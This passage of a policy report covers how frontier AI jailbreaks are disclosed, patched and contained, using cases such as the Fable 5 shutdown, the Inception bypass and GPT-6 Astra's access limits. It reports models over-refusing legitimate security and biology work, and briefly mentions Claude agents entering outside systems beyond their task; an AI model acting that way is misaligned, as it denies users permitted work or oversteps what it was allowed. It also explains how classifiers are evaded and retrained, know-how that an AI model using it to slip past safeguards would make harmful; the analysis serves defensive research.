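| OpenAI, CBRN | Bug bounty | Acceptance required; the NDA covers prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google | Feedback button and a form for legal complaints | Nowhere to describe the technique; no promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Bypasses excluded from its bounty |
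| Meta | None identified | Bypasses excluded from its disclosure programme |

Anthropic announced the HackerOne programme in July, together with its draft severity scale. The programme accepts reports of potential cyber bypasses of Fable 5. The model's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud, cheating in games or theft from cryptocurrency wallets, so a bypass that helps only with those presumably doesn't qualify.

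The terms are good by industry standards. A researcher who finds that a Fable 5 bypass also works on a rival's model can warn the rival, whereas the NDAs for the CBRN bounties leave it unclear whether she may. But the phrase "once timing is coordinated" sets no deadline for publication. If Anthropic and the researcher disagree about when to publish, the terms as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them don't settle who decides.

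The lack of payment is harder to defend. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic has itself argued that without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious person who finds a bypass may sell it on the black market. Sellers on Telegram were already offering bypasses of many models in June. Researchers who want credit or want the problem fixed will still report for free, but someone who could sell a bypass has less reason to report it through a form that pays nothing.

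Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber than about CBRN because of outside pressure, since after the June shutdown it badly needed to show that it had a credible way to receive reports. The timing supports this explanation. Anthropic may also have a better reason for secrecy in the CBRN programme, because nobody can take back a correct recipe for a pathogen once it has leaked. That would justify keeping prompts and answers confidential, but it would hardly justify banning any mention that a resolved bypass existed.

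Even researchers with good connections to developers can't be sure that a bypass they report will be fixed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers before release. He says the companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee that they will act. Researchers without contacts can fare worse. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal bypass, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

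Researchers also have to consider their own legal position. Asking a model for harmful output usually breaks its developer's usage policy, even when the purpose is to report the result. Many software disclosure programmes include a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, but that promise may not cover bypasses if the programme excludes them.

Developers can share findings with each other through an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum brokered among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders currently can't tell how much the members use it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish this. The agreement is limited because neither xAI nor DeepSeek belongs to the Forum.

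### How Amazon's finding travelled

Amazon had far better access to Anthropic than an independent researcher would, and the disclosure still went badly. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic promptly, but the White House also learned of the bypass only two days after the launch, and the order arrived the next day.

Anthropic therefore had at most three days to deal with the bypass, fewer than the seven days it gives a software vendor whose flaw attackers are already exploiting. The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic, because it could have switched off its model everywhere while it worked on a fix, which a software vendor can't do with its product.

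Amazon did not obviously break disclosure norms by going to the government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves want governments to hear about a bypass at the same time as developers. If officials had asked Amazon for its assessment, as Politico's source claimed, it was also responding to a request. The process lacked an agreed period for fixing the bypass and a written report that both sides could examine.

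It is unclear how Anthropic obtained the written report that it later gave to Katie Moussouris. The Atlantic, in a passage quoted by Willison, calls it the White House's report, while Moussouris attributes the research to Amazon. The government may have passed on Amazon's document. The route matters because Anthropic says the government had given it only a verbal summary when the order arrived, and engineers can't reproduce a bypass from a verbal summary.

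The disclosure to the public was also improvised. Moussouris published an account of the experiment, and within days Kahn and other journalists were describing the technique, about two weeks before Anthropic announced a classifier to block it. In ordinary coordinated disclosure, publishing before a fix was announced would be a serious breach. Here it did little direct harm, because nobody could use the technique against Fable 5 while it was offline. But Anthropic could no longer count on secrecy when it brought the model back.

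### The bypass that Anthropic had marked "resolved"

A complaint from December 2026 describes the opposite problem, a developer that allegedly had plenty of time and did too little. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an item on a Greek technology site, reports a researcher's claim that the company ignored his messages about a bypass. He had found seven ways past the safeguards of large language models, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both, and Anthropic marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market flotation, he retried one of them, Inception, and says that the same prompts still worked.

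The researcher is almost certainly David Kuszmar. The item links to *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* by Kuszmar (2026), an essay in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, and the CERT Coordination Center credits him, under a slightly different spelling, with reporting Inception. In the essay, published on 14 July, he says the bypasses worked on nearly all the major models and calls for slower deployment and more transparency.

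iGuRu.gr says that he described the bypasses in July with colleagues from the CERT team. July is the date of the essay, but Anthropic had known about Inception for much longer. The Center notified it in March 2025. If the complaint is accurate, the same prompts were working more than a year and a half later.

The Center's notice only partly supports the complaint. It lists no statement from Anthropic, but it also lists none from Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. DeepSeek's is the only developer statement listed. That is hard to reconcile with the notice's claim that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services. The Center last revised the notice four days after publication, so it wouldn't include any later reply from Anthropic.

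The Greek item also calls for caution because it is a second-hand account under the byline "newsbot", and Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered the complaint in public. The reported outputs concern petrol bombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment, so they don't show that Inception can get past Fable 5's cyber classifiers, although the Center did warn that Inception could help people write malicious software. The researcher also connects the bypass with incidents in which Claude agents entered outside systems. That connection looks weak, since an agent exceeding its task is a different failure from a user talking a model out of a refusal.

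Even so, the complaint points to a problem that a deadline alone would not solve. Anthropic might reasonably decide that a low-severity bypass isn't worth a fix that would block more legitimate requests, but it should then tell the reporter so rather than mark the bypass resolved. If it did fix Inception in 2025, a later model or classifier may have brought the weakness back without anyone noticing. Retesting the prompts from old reports on each new model would catch that, and it would take little work because the developer already has them.

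### Proposals for repair

In the newsletter AI Frontiers, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose two stages, the first of which developers can carry out on their own. Developers would rewrite their NDAs so that researchers must keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but may describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. The agreements would also let researchers tell governments and other affected developers about a bypass. Each company would publish its criteria for a severe bypass and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals. It would also accept reports of both cyber and CBRN bypasses all year.

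The second stage is an independent clearinghouse, modelled on the CERT Coordination Center. It would verify submitters' identities, grade all reports on one scale, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. An embargo would give developers reasonable time to fix the bypass. After the embargo, the researcher could publish with credit and collect a developer-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how frequent and severe bypasses are and how long each model takes to be patched.

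Part of the reporting system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the Center's coordination process. It depends on developers choosing to take part, and the Inception notice gives reason to doubt that they will.

Longpre and colleagues (2025) had made a broader case more than a year earlier in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which covers all kinds of flaws in general-purpose AI. They recommend standardized reports and rules of engagement for researchers, so that developers can reproduce a finding and judge its urgency. They also recommend shared infrastructure for sending each report to everyone affected by the flaw, since a flaw in one company's model often appears in another's.

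Their other main recommendation is legal protection for researchers. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a wide scope and a safe harbour, a commitment not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and follow the programme's rules. Researchers would no longer have to confess to breaking the usage policy in order to report a problem. The safe harbour wouldn't protect people who use "research" as an excuse for an attack, because they would have broken the rules.

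But a company can waive only its own claims. Kahn describes a similar problem with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding export-control agreement among 42 countries. Its members added exemptions for defensive security, which let researchers share information about flaws across borders without criminal liability. It is unclear whether those exemptions would cover a working bypass of an AI model, especially if a government had just placed that model under export controls.

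The clearinghouse is the most useful of these ideas for a bypass like Inception, which affected many companies. It is also the riskiest, because it would hold working bypasses of every leading model in one place, and a thief who broke in would get far more than any single researcher could leak. Gleave's organisation might also gain work from it, since the plan relies on outside specialists to check submissions. Neither objection rules out the clearinghouse, but it would need strict security and conflict-of-interest rules from the start.

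The harder problem is that governments might act before the embargo ends. Under the proposal, the clearinghouse would tell them about a bypass at once and give developers time to fix it, but it couldn't make governments wait. In June, officials acted the day after they heard about a bypass. Developers may be reluctant to join if reporting could lead to the same response, unless governments first say what kind of finding would make them step in early. Voluntary reporting is also separate from the incident reports that some laws require, which developers must file even during an embargo.

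## How fast can a bypass be patched, and at what cost?

A developer that learns of a bypass can probably train a fix within days or weeks. The fix usually blocks some legitimate work too, and Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 suggests that unblocking that work takes longer than blocking the bypass.

### Six steps from report to fix

Time-to-patch is the time from the report of a bypass to the deployment of a tested fix. For the bypass that Amazon's researchers found, it was about three weeks, from the launch week of 9 June 2026 to 1 July. The table divides that time into six steps, some of which overlapped.

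| Step | What the developer does | What happened with Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Receive | Gets a report detailed enough to act on | Amazon told Anthropic at some point between 9 and 12 June |
| Reproduce | Confirms that the technique works | Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration by 12 June |
| Grade | Works out what the technique gives an attacker | First verdict on 12 June; fuller comparison with other models by 30 June |
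| Build a fix | Trains a classifier to recognise the technique | Finished by 30 June; Anthropic gives no exact date |
| Test | Checks what the fix blocks, rightly and wrongly | CAISI tested the new safeguards; Anthropic gives no dates |
| Deploy | Switches the fix on for users | 1 July, the day after the government lifted its controls |

Anthropic completed the early steps quickly. Anthropic says that by the evening of 12 June it had seen the technique in use and compared the results with what other public models could do.

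It is much harder to tell how long the fix took to build. Anthropic announced the new classifier 18 days after the order, and in that time it had to train the classifier and persuade the government to lift the controls. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on the training, so the technical work and the negotiations overlapped. Anthropic may have finished the classifier in a week and spent most of the remaining time getting approval, or it may have kept training until 29 June. The fix was therefore finished at most 18 days after the order, and possibly much sooner.

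In the press report *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*, Jacobs writes that Anthropic had earlier rerouted certain risky prompts to a weaker model as a stopgap. This may just be the diversion to Opus 4.8 that Fable 5 had from launch. If it was a separate measure, it could only have protected users before the model went offline on 12 June.

Testing can also continue after deployment. UK AISI could not verify OpenAI's final update after the GPT-5.5 bypass, so it is unclear whether or when OpenAI fixed the bypass.

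### How a patch works

Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how it trained the June classifier, but its researchers have published work on the general method. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version, in which developers watch for new bypasses and block each kind soon after seeing a few examples. The paper argued that developers kept trying to build defences that would stop every attack, and that attackers had publicly broken some of the best of these within hours of release.

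The method starts with one successful bypass. A language model summarises how the bypass works and writes many imitations aimed at other harmful requests. The developer then trains a classifier to distinguish the imitations from a large set of harmless requests. Without the harmless requests, the classifier could do well in training by blocking everything.

Finally, the developer sets a threshold for the classifier, which scores each request by how dangerous it looks. The system blocks requests that score above the threshold. Peng and colleagues chose a threshold that kept the refusal rate the same as before the fix, measured on WildChat, a collection of real queries to ChatGPT.

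Researchers tested five ways of responding to a bypass, using six kinds of attack on three models, including GPT-4o. Retraining the classifier that screens incoming requests worked best. With one example of each attack, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% for variants not used in the retraining. Attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time on average when the researchers repeated the original example in training, compared with 1.3% when they generated 1,000 imitations of each example.

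These are laboratory results on 2024 models, and the harmful requests were general rather than a set of cyber tasks. The researchers also assumed that a developer can recognise a successful bypass after the model has answered. That is often difficult, especially when the answer looks like ordinary programming.

Anthropic later made the training data easier to revise. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not ask for. A language model uses these rules to generate large numbers of example requests and answers. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain. The rules also help when a classifier has learned the wrong definition of harmful content, which more examples of one bypass would not fix.

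### What the classifiers cost to run

A classifier uses computing power on every conversation, including the vast majority that are harmless. Anthropic reports that the first constitutional classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, while the January 2026 version raised them by about 1%.

Most of the saving comes from running the compute-heavy classifier on only about 5.5% of traffic, which a lightweight probe selects by screening every conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high. The probe can have a low threshold for flagging because its false alarms only trigger a check by the classifier.

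The probe also averages its score over a run of words, so a single alarming word doesn't block a harmless answer. The system checks an answer while the model is still writing it, so one wrong flag would cut off the rest.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, a serious bypass is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Running cost (first design = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Real requests refused |
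| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 3.5 | About 5 | 0.050% |

The evidence for the fall in cost is stronger than the evidence for the latest improvement in security. Testers found one serious bypass of the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous design's rate, they would have been expected to find about 1.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The test questions also did not cover cyberattacks.

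If a cyber version needs similarly little computing power to run, a developer no longer has much reason to delay a patch to save computing power. The main drawback is the legitimate work that the patch blocks.

### One million requests, two thresholds

An invented example shows why even an accurate classifier blocks so many harmless requests. Suppose a model receives one million requests, of which 200 are harmful. The developer can choose between a lenient threshold, which catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, and a strict threshold, which catches 99% and wrongly blocks 2%.

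| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests blocked | 180 | 198 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 1,000 | About 20,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | About 15% | About 1% |

The strict threshold stops 18 more harmful requests and blocks about 19,000 more harmless ones, or more than 1,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. That might be justified if each of the 18 could lead to an attack on a hospital, but it would not be if any rival model would provide the same help. The capability gain should therefore influence the choice of threshold.

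Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Retraining can reduce both, because a better classifier gives harmful and harmless requests more clearly different scores. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, retraining stopped far more attacks with only a small increase in refusals. But they acknowledge that the harmless queries used for training came from the same collection as those used to measure refusals, which probably made the increase look smaller than it would otherwise have been.

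A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate for one group of users. Few queries in a general collection of chatbot queries come from people testing a program's security, so a cyber classifier could refuse only 0.1% of the collection and still make the model nearly useless to a security team.

### What the Fable 5 patch achieved

Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. The company says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. CAISI tested the new safeguards, but the percentage is Anthropic's own, and Anthropic does not give the number of trials.

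The figure covers one technique. TechSpot's summary above Jacobs's article says the new safeguards block nearly all known exploits, a much broader claim than Anthropic made.

Even for that technique, 99% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that the classifier blocks exactly 99% of attempts and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is then

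1 − 0.99^*n*

This comes to about 63% after 100 attempts. The real risk may be much lower, because repeated attempts are not independent and Anthropic says the attempts that still get through are harmless. Still, the classifier works best alongside another safeguard that stops a user from repeating the same attempt 100 times.

Anthropic acknowledges that the patch also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. The safeguards were already broad before the patch. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the magazine CSO that at launch Fable 5 had diverted his routine incident response work to Opus 4.8. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* shows that the launch version diverted 100% of the tasks on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

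These false positives were probably hard to avoid because the bypass used what Moussouris considered an ordinary defensive request. A classifier trained to block such requests will tend to block programmers who ask for similar help. Peng and colleagues had an easier task because several of their attacks looked quite unlike anything an ordinary user would type.

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could produce the same results, the patch bought little security in return for the work it blocked.

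### Winning back blocked work

The biology safeguards on Fable 5 are the best public evidence of how long it takes to reverse overblocking. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June with safeguards that blocked almost all biology queries. It announced a narrower classifier on 7 August, just over eight weeks later, although the model was offline for nearly three of those weeks.

Anthropic says the revision took "several weeks". Staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still blocked harmful requests and dual-use research.

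In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related diversions by about 85%. People asking about lab results or symptoms should see far fewer of them. But Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company plans to give trusted people in those fields different access.

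Anthropic had deliberately started with a very broad block and was not patching a bypass, but the case helps explain why blocking can be quicker than unblocking. A developer needs examples of a known technique to block it, but to allow more work safely, it has to describe many legitimate uses and then check that none of them gives attackers a new way in.

Anthropic said in June that it would also refine the cyber classifier. In November, Fable 5.2 blocked fewer requests than its predecessor, but that comparison doesn't isolate the false positives added by the June patch, so nobody outside the company can tell how long they affected programmers.

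### Why variants survive

A reworded bypass can get past a retrained classifier because the classifier learns only an approximate boundary from examples. CNAS accepts that better data makes the boundary more accurate but concludes that it "remains exploitable".

Peng and colleagues found that retraining cut the success rate of known kinds of attack to 0.4% of its original level, and that of variants to 6.4%. The difference was greater for cruder fixes, such as filters that search for particular patterns of text, which worked well on known attacks but noticeably worse on altered versions.

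Real attackers may do better than those variants did, because they can test the new classifier and adapt to it, whereas the researchers fixed their variants in advance. The researchers also warn that people who learn how a rapid-response system works may design attacks against its weaknesses.

Sometimes the weakness is in the design of the safeguards, and more training examples aren't enough to fix it. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers assessed requests and answers separately. Further testing revealed classes of attack that exploited this, so the company built classifiers that assess both together. Its paper on the redesigned system came out about a year after the paper on the original. One of the intermediate designs withstood attacks by participants in Anthropic's bounty programme, but experts outside the programme still found universal bypasses, using automated tools and substantial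 effort.

A patch can be worthwhile even if attackers find a variant of the bypass, because some ways around a classifier make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. If a patch leaves attackers with only variants like these, they gain less. But one attack reduced accuracy less than the other, so a skilled attacker may be able to find a variant that does less damage.

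### Monitoring and bans

Monitoring helps find the variants that a patch misses. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic uses its 30 days of stored traffic to look for new bypasses and reduce false positives. The developer can then use a successful bypass found in the logs as an example for generating the next round of training data.

Bans make repeated bypass attempts harder. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends a user's account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans them. Its staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name.

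One proposal is to measure the deterrent effect of account bans in time. During safeguard tests, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. It doesn't carry out the bans, because that would interrupt the search for bypasses. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. If a replacement account takes two days to obtain, five bans add ten days to an attack.

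Under the strict threshold in the invented example, about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless, so banning users just for triggering the classifier would ban mostly honest people. Security professionals would be most at risk, because their normal work triggers it repeatedly. Human review is slower, but it can consider whether a user keeps rephrasing the same refused request or just has a job that involves software flaws.

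### Anthropic's response commitments

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it promised to begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of bypass, and said it was creating a team to watch the main channels for bypass reports around the clock. It also promised to investigate significant bypasses quickly, notify the government and share new safeguards for independent testing.

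The first promise covers only the most severe class of bypass. Anthropic's example is one that somebody is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banking systems. The commitment takes effect once Anthropic has confirmed the severity, so the time spent reproducing and grading the bypass doesn't count. The promise to "begin deploying" also sets no deadline for finishing.

Round-the-clock monitoring speeds up the first step, which can otherwise take a whole weekend. It would have made little difference in June, when Anthropic learned of the bypass promptly and the dispute was over what it meant. It would help more with a report from a stranger, provided the people on duty can reproduce a bypass and have the authority to act on it.

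None of these promises sets a deadline in hours or days for less extreme cases. Some bypasses take much longer to fix than others, so a fixed deadline for every fix would be unwise. But the company could set separate targets for confirming a report and for putting a temporary measure in place, because neither depends on how long it takes to train a good classifier.

### How much delay is tolerable?

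A developer can work out how fast it needs to respond to a bypass from how long attackers would need to cause serious harm with it. Clymer and colleagues, including researchers at Redwood Research and UK AISI, compare these two times in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model's lack of dangerous skill from those that rely on safeguards. A cyber-capable model needs the second kind, which depends on the safeguards continuing to work.

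Clymer and colleagues start with an estimate of the annual risk:

Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year to cause large-scale harm, and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers persist, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for an attacker who persists for time *t*. The developer compares the result with the risk if the model did not exist. The difference is the harm the model adds, which has to stay below a threshold chosen in advance.

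In this model, safeguards reduce the risk by wasting attackers' time. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 200 requests and can use ten answers a day. Without safeguards, he has what he needs after 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, he finishes on day 80, and many attackers will have given up by then. A universal bypass removes most of those 60 days at once.

The risk takes time to reach its new level after a bypass, because attackers still need to complete their plans. In an example simulation, the risk crosses the threshold three months after a universal bypass appears. The developer is assumed to correct the problem within one month of noticing it, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. That is fast enough if the developer notices in time, but if a bypass circulated secretly for ten weeks, the correction would probably come too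 late.

To notice bypasses in time, the hypothetical developer keeps red-teaming after launch, searches the internet and black markets for them, and pays for reports. It also retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly found bypasses. The paper recommends practising the response before release, so that staff know they can complete it within the month.

The paper calls the one-month period arbitrary and warns that the estimates in the simulation are highly uncertain. The simulation is useful because it shows that the time to notice a bypass plus the time to correct it must be shorter than the time the risk takes to cross the threshold. A developer could use this condition to justify leaving an AI model online while it trains a patch, and a government could use it to ask which of those times the developer had measured.

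The example is a poor fit for cyberattacks. It concerns novices with less than $30,000 who work on an attempt for at least two weeks, and parts of it are written with pathogens in mind. The paper leaves threats that develop much faster as an open problem. Peng and colleagues also caution that rapid response may be inadequate where a single harmful answer can do substantial damage.

Mythos wrote its Windows exploit in 31 minutes, and the DeepSeek agent's break-ins at the European telecommunications provider took just over two weeks. That entire campaign would have fit within a one-month grace period, or within the 18 days between the order against Fable 5 and its patch.

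If a bypass makes such attacks possible, the developer needs a temporary measure within hours. The developer could lower the blocking threshold for all cyber requests, or divert them all to a weaker model, while training a more precise classifier. Either measure would block much legitimate work for days or weeks. The developer can limit this disruption by preparing the measure before launch and deciding in advance when to remove it.

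## When should access be restricted or the model withdrawn?

A developer that learns of a bypass will usually work on a patch, but it also has to decide how much access to allow until the patch is ready. Restricting access makes sense if it prevents more harm than it causes by blocking legitimate work. Withdrawing the model makes sense only if the harm from the bypass is much larger, or if it could be and nobody has had time to check.

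### A simple comparison of costs

An invented example shows how the choice depends on the size of the harm. Let *h* be the harm that attackers do each day while the bypass works and everyone has access. Let *c* be the cost of a day without the model, including the defensive work that people can't do. A restriction removes a share *r* of the harm, at a share *s* of the cost of a full withdrawal. The daily cost of each option is then:

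- *h* if the model stays open
- (1 − *r*)*h* + *sc* if the developer restricts access
- *c* if the developer withdraws the model

Suppose *c* is 10, *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.2, so the restriction stops four-fifths of the harm at a fifth of the cost. Restricting access then costs 0.2*h* + 2 a day.

| Daily harm (*h*) | Stay open | Restrict | Withdraw | Cheapest option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
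| 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 10 | Stay open |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 10 | Restrict |
| 60 | 60 | 14 | 10 | Withdraw |

Staying open leads to the lowest loss when *h* is below 2.5, restriction when it is between 2.5 and 40, and withdrawal when it is above 40. A developer with no way to restrict access would have to switch from open to withdrawn at *h* = 10. It would then leave the model open when *h* is between 2.5 and 10 and withdraw it when *h* is between 10 and 40, although restriction would lead to a lower loss in both ranges.

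In general, restriction causes the smallest total loss when *h* is between *sc*/*r* and (1 − *s*)*c*/(1 − *r*). That range exists only if *r* is greater than *s*, so the restriction must stop a larger share of the harm than of the legitimate use. Better targeting widens the range. If a restriction stopped 90% of the harm and 10% of the legitimate use, it would be the best option for *h* between about 1.1 and 90.

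### What the comparison leaves out

The biggest omission is uncertainty about *h*. In June 2026 Anthropic thought the bypass of Fable 5 was close to harmless, while the administration thought it might be very dangerous. If there is a 90% chance that *h* is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 500, the expected harm is 50.9 a day, and withdrawal is the best option even though the bypass is probably trivial.

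But if a test can settle the question in two days, the loss from withdrawal is only 20, and nine times out of ten the developer can reopen the model afterwards. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to withdraw the model briefly for testing, but a much weaker reason to keep it withdrawn for long.

A developer can restore a withdrawn model, but some harm from an attack is permanent, such as the theft of a hospital's patient records. The comparison accounts for this only if *h* includes all the lasting damage from an attack, not just the immediate damage. Withdrawal can also cause lasting damage. While the model is unavailable, an attacker may break in through a flaw that a defender would have found with the model's help, and restoring the model later doesn't undo the break-in.

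Attackers may also move to a model with weaker safeguards. If half of the harm that a restriction or withdrawal would prevent happens anyway through another model, each measure has half the benefit and the same drawbacks, so both thresholds double, to 5 and 80. This adjustment is unnecessary if *h* includes only the capability gain, which already accounts for what attackers can do with other tools.

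Honest users also switch to other models. Matt Brown, a security consultant, told IBTimes UK (*OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*) that overly cautious safeguards were encouraging him to invest in his own hardware and in other models. He used GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to find hidden Bluetooth commands in the gas monitor on his propane tank. A user who can switch loses less from a restriction, which lowers *c*. But the developer can no longer see what he does, and it would also lose sight of a malicious user who switched.

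### Four forms of restriction

Restrictions differ in whom they stop, so the right one depends on how the bypass works and who has it.

| Restriction | What it stops | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verified users only | Anonymous users, including anyone with a copied bypass prompt | Stolen accounts, and verified people who exceed their permission |
| Disabled functions | Requests for the most dangerous kinds of work | Bypasses of the block itself, and misuse of the remaining functions |
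| Weaker fallback model | Use of the stronger model on diverted requests | Whatever the weaker model will do, and requests the classifier fails to divert |
| Staged customer groups | Wide exposure before the developer has seen the model in use | Everything, once the last group has access |

Verifying users is the most useful of these restrictions once a bypass has leaked. Someone who can't open an account can't use a published prompt, and the developer can hold verified users responsible for what they do.

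If a developer disables exploit writing with a classifier that blocks requests for it, the original bypass may also get past the classifier. Offering the model only through a product like Claude Security, where customers can't prompt it directly, gives attackers far less opportunity to use a bypass, but it also prevents honest customers from making unusual requests.

Diverting requests to a weaker fallback model limits the damage to what that model can do. Fable 5 already diverts blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and in an emergency Anthropic could divert every request that touches on security. That should work against a bypass that hides the danger of a request but not its subject, though it would be less reliable against one that makes the request look like ordinary programming.

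Staged release, in which a developer gives access to one group of users at a time, helps mainly at launch or when a withdrawn model returns. It lets the developer notice mistakes while few people are affected. The early groups are usually trusted customers, who have little reason to look for bypasses, so a first week without reported problems is better evidence of a low false positive rate than of resistance to attack.

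### How OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combined verification, disabled functions and staging when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It imposed these limits because of the model's capabilities rather than in response to a bypass, but a developer could tighten the same controls after one.

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cyber skill. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

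At launch, only a small group of "alpha testers" had full access to the cyber functions. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that they included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name them. OpenAI planned to extend advanced defensive use to more people through Daybreak Blue, an access tier for approved defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* recommends that most of these defenders start with this tier.

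OpenAI released the model to general customers in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme received it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow "in the coming days". Even this short delay annoyed users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for it.

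A monitoring system blocks people outside the trusted programme from running large-scale automated searches for flaws and from developing exploits that chain several flaws together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completes far more permitted work when users are verified. It completed 2.4% of tasks requiring a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real, with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On tasks in which the user tests a system by attacking it, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

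Daybreak Blue still has limits. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber work, much of it presumably outside the tier's defensive purpose. In the cost comparison, verification lowers *s* for approved defenders while keeping *r* high, provided the people OpenAI approves are who they say they are.

Attackers therefore have a reason to steal a verified account instead of looking for a bypass. OpenAI lists compromised trusted identities among the threats it plans for, and requires individual users to turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue.

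OpenAI also adjusts the limits for each account. It applies a stricter refusal setting to accounts it considers higher risk, which makes Astra refuse most of the dual-use requests it would normally allow. Depending on the account's behaviour, OpenAI can also add monitoring, block more requests, ask the user to apply for trusted access, remove advanced functions, or suspend or ban the account. A business that builds a product on Astra can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

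These account-level controls are a promising response to a bypass that few people have, because they affect little legitimate work, but they depend on identifying the right accounts. IBTimes UK reports that one person said OpenAI had banned his account for reverse-engineering Samsung televisions (analysing their software to see how it works). An OpenAI engineer replied that people shouldn't lose their accounts just for reverse engineering, called the blocks largely accidental, and said the company was fixing the problem.

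The completion rates come from OpenAI and cover ordinary requests, so they don't measure how well Astra's limits hold up against someone trying to bypass them. In a separate test on difficult bypass prompts, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests without help from the classifiers, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside red-teaming firms found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria, which require the bypassed model to remain capable. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new bypasses that got the model to help with exploits, which the company says it addressed before release.

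OpenAI had a commercial reason to restrict Astra this way. According to Fortune, it sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue, so verified access is a product as well as a safeguard. But defenders were already complaining, and many had been running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also expected Astra's launch safeguards to cause more friction than it ultimately wanted.

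### The case for taking Fable 5 offline

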